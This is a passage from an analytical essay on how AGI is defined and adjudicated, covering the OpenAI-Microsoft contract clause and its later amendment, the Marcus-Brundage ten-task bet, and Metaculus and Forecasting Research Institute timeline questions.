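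Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some Microsoft executives thought the contract's AGI clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that the company accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI in 2019. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. That would have been weak grounds, since programming is only one occupation and the contract required AGI to cover most valuable work.

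### A test based on profit

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a more concrete test. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

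It is unclear how this test related to the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents it as an extra requirement, while Futurism describes "sufficient AGI" as something OpenAI could also declare.

Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it is a poor measure of general intelligence. Suppose a chatbot that forgets every conversation makes a profit of $200 a year from each of 100 million subscribers. That is $20 billion a year, so it would reach $100 billion in five years. A system that could do any job would make no profit if its owner supplied it at cost. The reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, so someone might still have had to estimate how much a system could make.

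The test made an early declaration less likely. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

### An independent panel

The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration. OpenAI (2025) listed several things that depended on the result:

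- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although it would spread the payments over a longer period.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. Until then, its Azure cloud service would also be the only one to offer OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models.

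Microsoft's basic right to use OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on AGI. It ran through 2032 and covered models built after any declaration of AGI.

The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer end its payments on its own. But the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI, and the announcement did not identify the panel's members or who would choose them.

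Both companies had an interest in the verdict. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so for every dollar OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would have lost a dollar and gained roughly 27 cents in share value, ignoring tax. It therefore had good reason to hope the panel would find that AGI had not arrived. The Decoder objected that the companies with the most at stake were still deciding the matter. That seems too harsh if the panel was independent, but nobody outside the companies could check whether it was.

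### What depends on a declaration now

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they amended the agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to it now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

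Willison concluded that the clause was dead, and The Decoder agreed. This is an inference, because Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or the rights to research methods. Some part of the old arrangement could survive in the unpublished terms. But Brockman's remark in September that the word "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract supports Willison's reading. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* also didn't mention a board decision on AGI or keeping AGI from Microsoft.

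On the public evidence, no payment or licence between the companies now depends on a declaration of AGI, and OpenAI does not appear to have made one.

The timing affects how strong Brockman's AGI claim is as evidence. A formal declaration in March 2026 could have saved OpenAI money, but experts would have had to verify it first. By September, he could say that AGI had arrived without such a check, because the amendment had apparently removed the only independent review the two companies had agreed to. The amendment had also removed one motive for declaring AGI early.

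### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has tried to settle the question with bets since at least 2022, when he and Wadhwa challenged Musk over his optimism about AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). On 30 December 2024 he agreed a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks below by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage) sorts the tasks into three levels of difficulty.

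| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters. Do the same for a new novel. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve puzzles in it. |
| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. |
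| The most proficient humans | Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Convert written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. |

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Both men also promised to donate their full amounts whatever happens, so the winner in effect decides where all $22,000 goes. This makes the stakes much more even than 10 to 1. Without that promise, Brundage would need to be more than 91% sure of winning for the bet to look favourable. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

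The last four tasks are far beyond most people. A system that did everything in the first two rows would have six successes, and converting proofs would bring it to seven. To reach eight, it would still have to write a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Hardly any human has done even one of these three things, and most who have would fail several of the other tasks.

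The proof task is also strict. A later clarification suggests testing the system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring it to convert all of them correctly. A system that converts 95% of papers correctly would have only a 36% chance of passing.

One reader of the bet objected that the hardest creative and scientific tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and Forrester makes a similar complaint. They are right if the list is meant to define AGI, but Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. A high bar is reasonable for that purpose because it makes a false positive unlikely, but it also means Marcus could win the bet even if AGI had arrived.

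Marcus cited the ten tasks in his reply to Huang's announcement, according to the AGI Society. The tasks can support his complaint that Huang offered no evidence, but failing them is not enough to show that Astra isn't AGI.

Both men must agree on the judges, who have broad discretion. The judges can take months, consult anyone, and count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it, provided it could be done at modest cost. This is fairer than letting either man keep score. At the end of 2025 Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". After Astra's release he credited it with only one or two, according to a brief second-hand summary in 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. His counts may be right, but he has a stake in the bet.

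### Three forecasting questions

Forecasting websites avoid part of this problem by having someone outside the bet decide. Metaculus, which collects predictions from the public, has run two questions about AGI since before ChatGPT existed. One asks when a "weakly general AI" will be announced, and the other asks about the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, uses a much more demanding definition than either Metaculus question.

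| Question | What the system must do | Latest central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test in text, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, beat three-quarters of students at SAT mathematics, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | August 2028, as of 26 July 2026 |
| First general AI system | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, assemble a complicated model car, and do very well on academic questions and programming problems | October 2032, as of 26 July 2026 |
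| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026 |

All these forecasts predate the release of Astra, so they don't show how it changed people's expectations.

The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the experts' median probability of that is 80%. Their probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about half of 80%, or 40%. This is approximate because the two medians may come from different experts.

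Even the easier Metaculus question is hard to settle. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, considered three of the four tests met. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with passing the pronoun test and GPT-4 with passing the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But those are three different models, and Metaculus requires one unified system to pass all four tests.

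A later model could probably pass all three tests, but the SAT test also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has probably seen more than that, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. A strict judge could therefore reject a model that does far better at mathematics than the question requires.

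### Definitions or expectations?

The earliest and latest forecasts in the table are about 21 years apart, and some of that gap clearly comes from the definitions. The two Metaculus questions differ mainly in what counts as AGI, and their forecasts are about four years apart, even though both forecasts are from the same date and the questions have similar numbers of forecasters (about 1,800 and 1,900).

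Another part comes from different expectations. The institute's experts and superforecasters gave dates three years apart for the same question. People can also be very unsure about timing under one definition. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

That leaves about 14 years between October 2032 and the superforecasters' 2047. The two forecasts use different definitions and different forecasters, and only the later one assumes that AGI arrives this century, so nobody can say precisely how much of the gap each difference explains. The definition probably explains much of it. The word "every" means that a system could outperform top professionals in 495 out of 500 occupations and still not qualify. By contrast, the harder Metaculus question tests practical skill with a single model car.

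Different expectations about AI progress may also explain much of the gap between 2028 and 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Asking both groups to forecast under both definitions would separate the effect of expectations from the effect of definitions. Until someone does that, it would be a mistake to attribute all 22 years to disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

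### What a fixed-weight system would have to do

None of these definitions mentions weights. Under the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, as under the Charter, a system had to learn after release only if the work required it, and the profit test required even less.

Only one of the ten tasks in the bet, the one about video games, explicitly requires learning, and Brundage can win without completing that task. Marcus and Brundage also allow some tailoring of a system to each task, using perhaps $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work, so engineers could do much of the adapting. The judges may consider how general the resulting system is, and could object if each task needed what was really a separate system.

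Montezuma's Revenge is a harder test for a fixed-weight system. A player has to learn the game from less than 100 hours of play. If a model took in one image a second and each image used 250 tokens, 100 hours would come to 90 million tokens, or 90 times what a million-token context window could hold. Unless the model passed the test before its context window filled, it would need to keep good notes about where it had been. Astra's notes on unfamiliar games suggest that this is possible, although those games were turn-based and Montezuma's Revenge requires quick reactions.

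The harder Metaculus question requires less memory. A two-hour conversation can fit in a context window, so a system could satisfy it even if it remembered nothing the next morning. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires much more, because a top bookkeeper, psychotherapist or manager knows things about particular clients and colleagues that took months to learn. A fixed-weight system with notes could still qualify, but only if the notes made it better than those professionals at the whole job.

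| How the question is settled | Who judges | The judge's interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | OpenAI stood to gain from a "yes" |
| OpenAI's contract from October 2025 to April 2026 | An expert panel, after a declaration by OpenAI | Unknown, since OpenAI named no members |
| The bet between Marcus and Brundage | A panel that both men accept | None apparent |
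| The Metaculus questions | Metaculus | None apparent |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's question | A majority of its panel | Members may want to defend their own forecasts |
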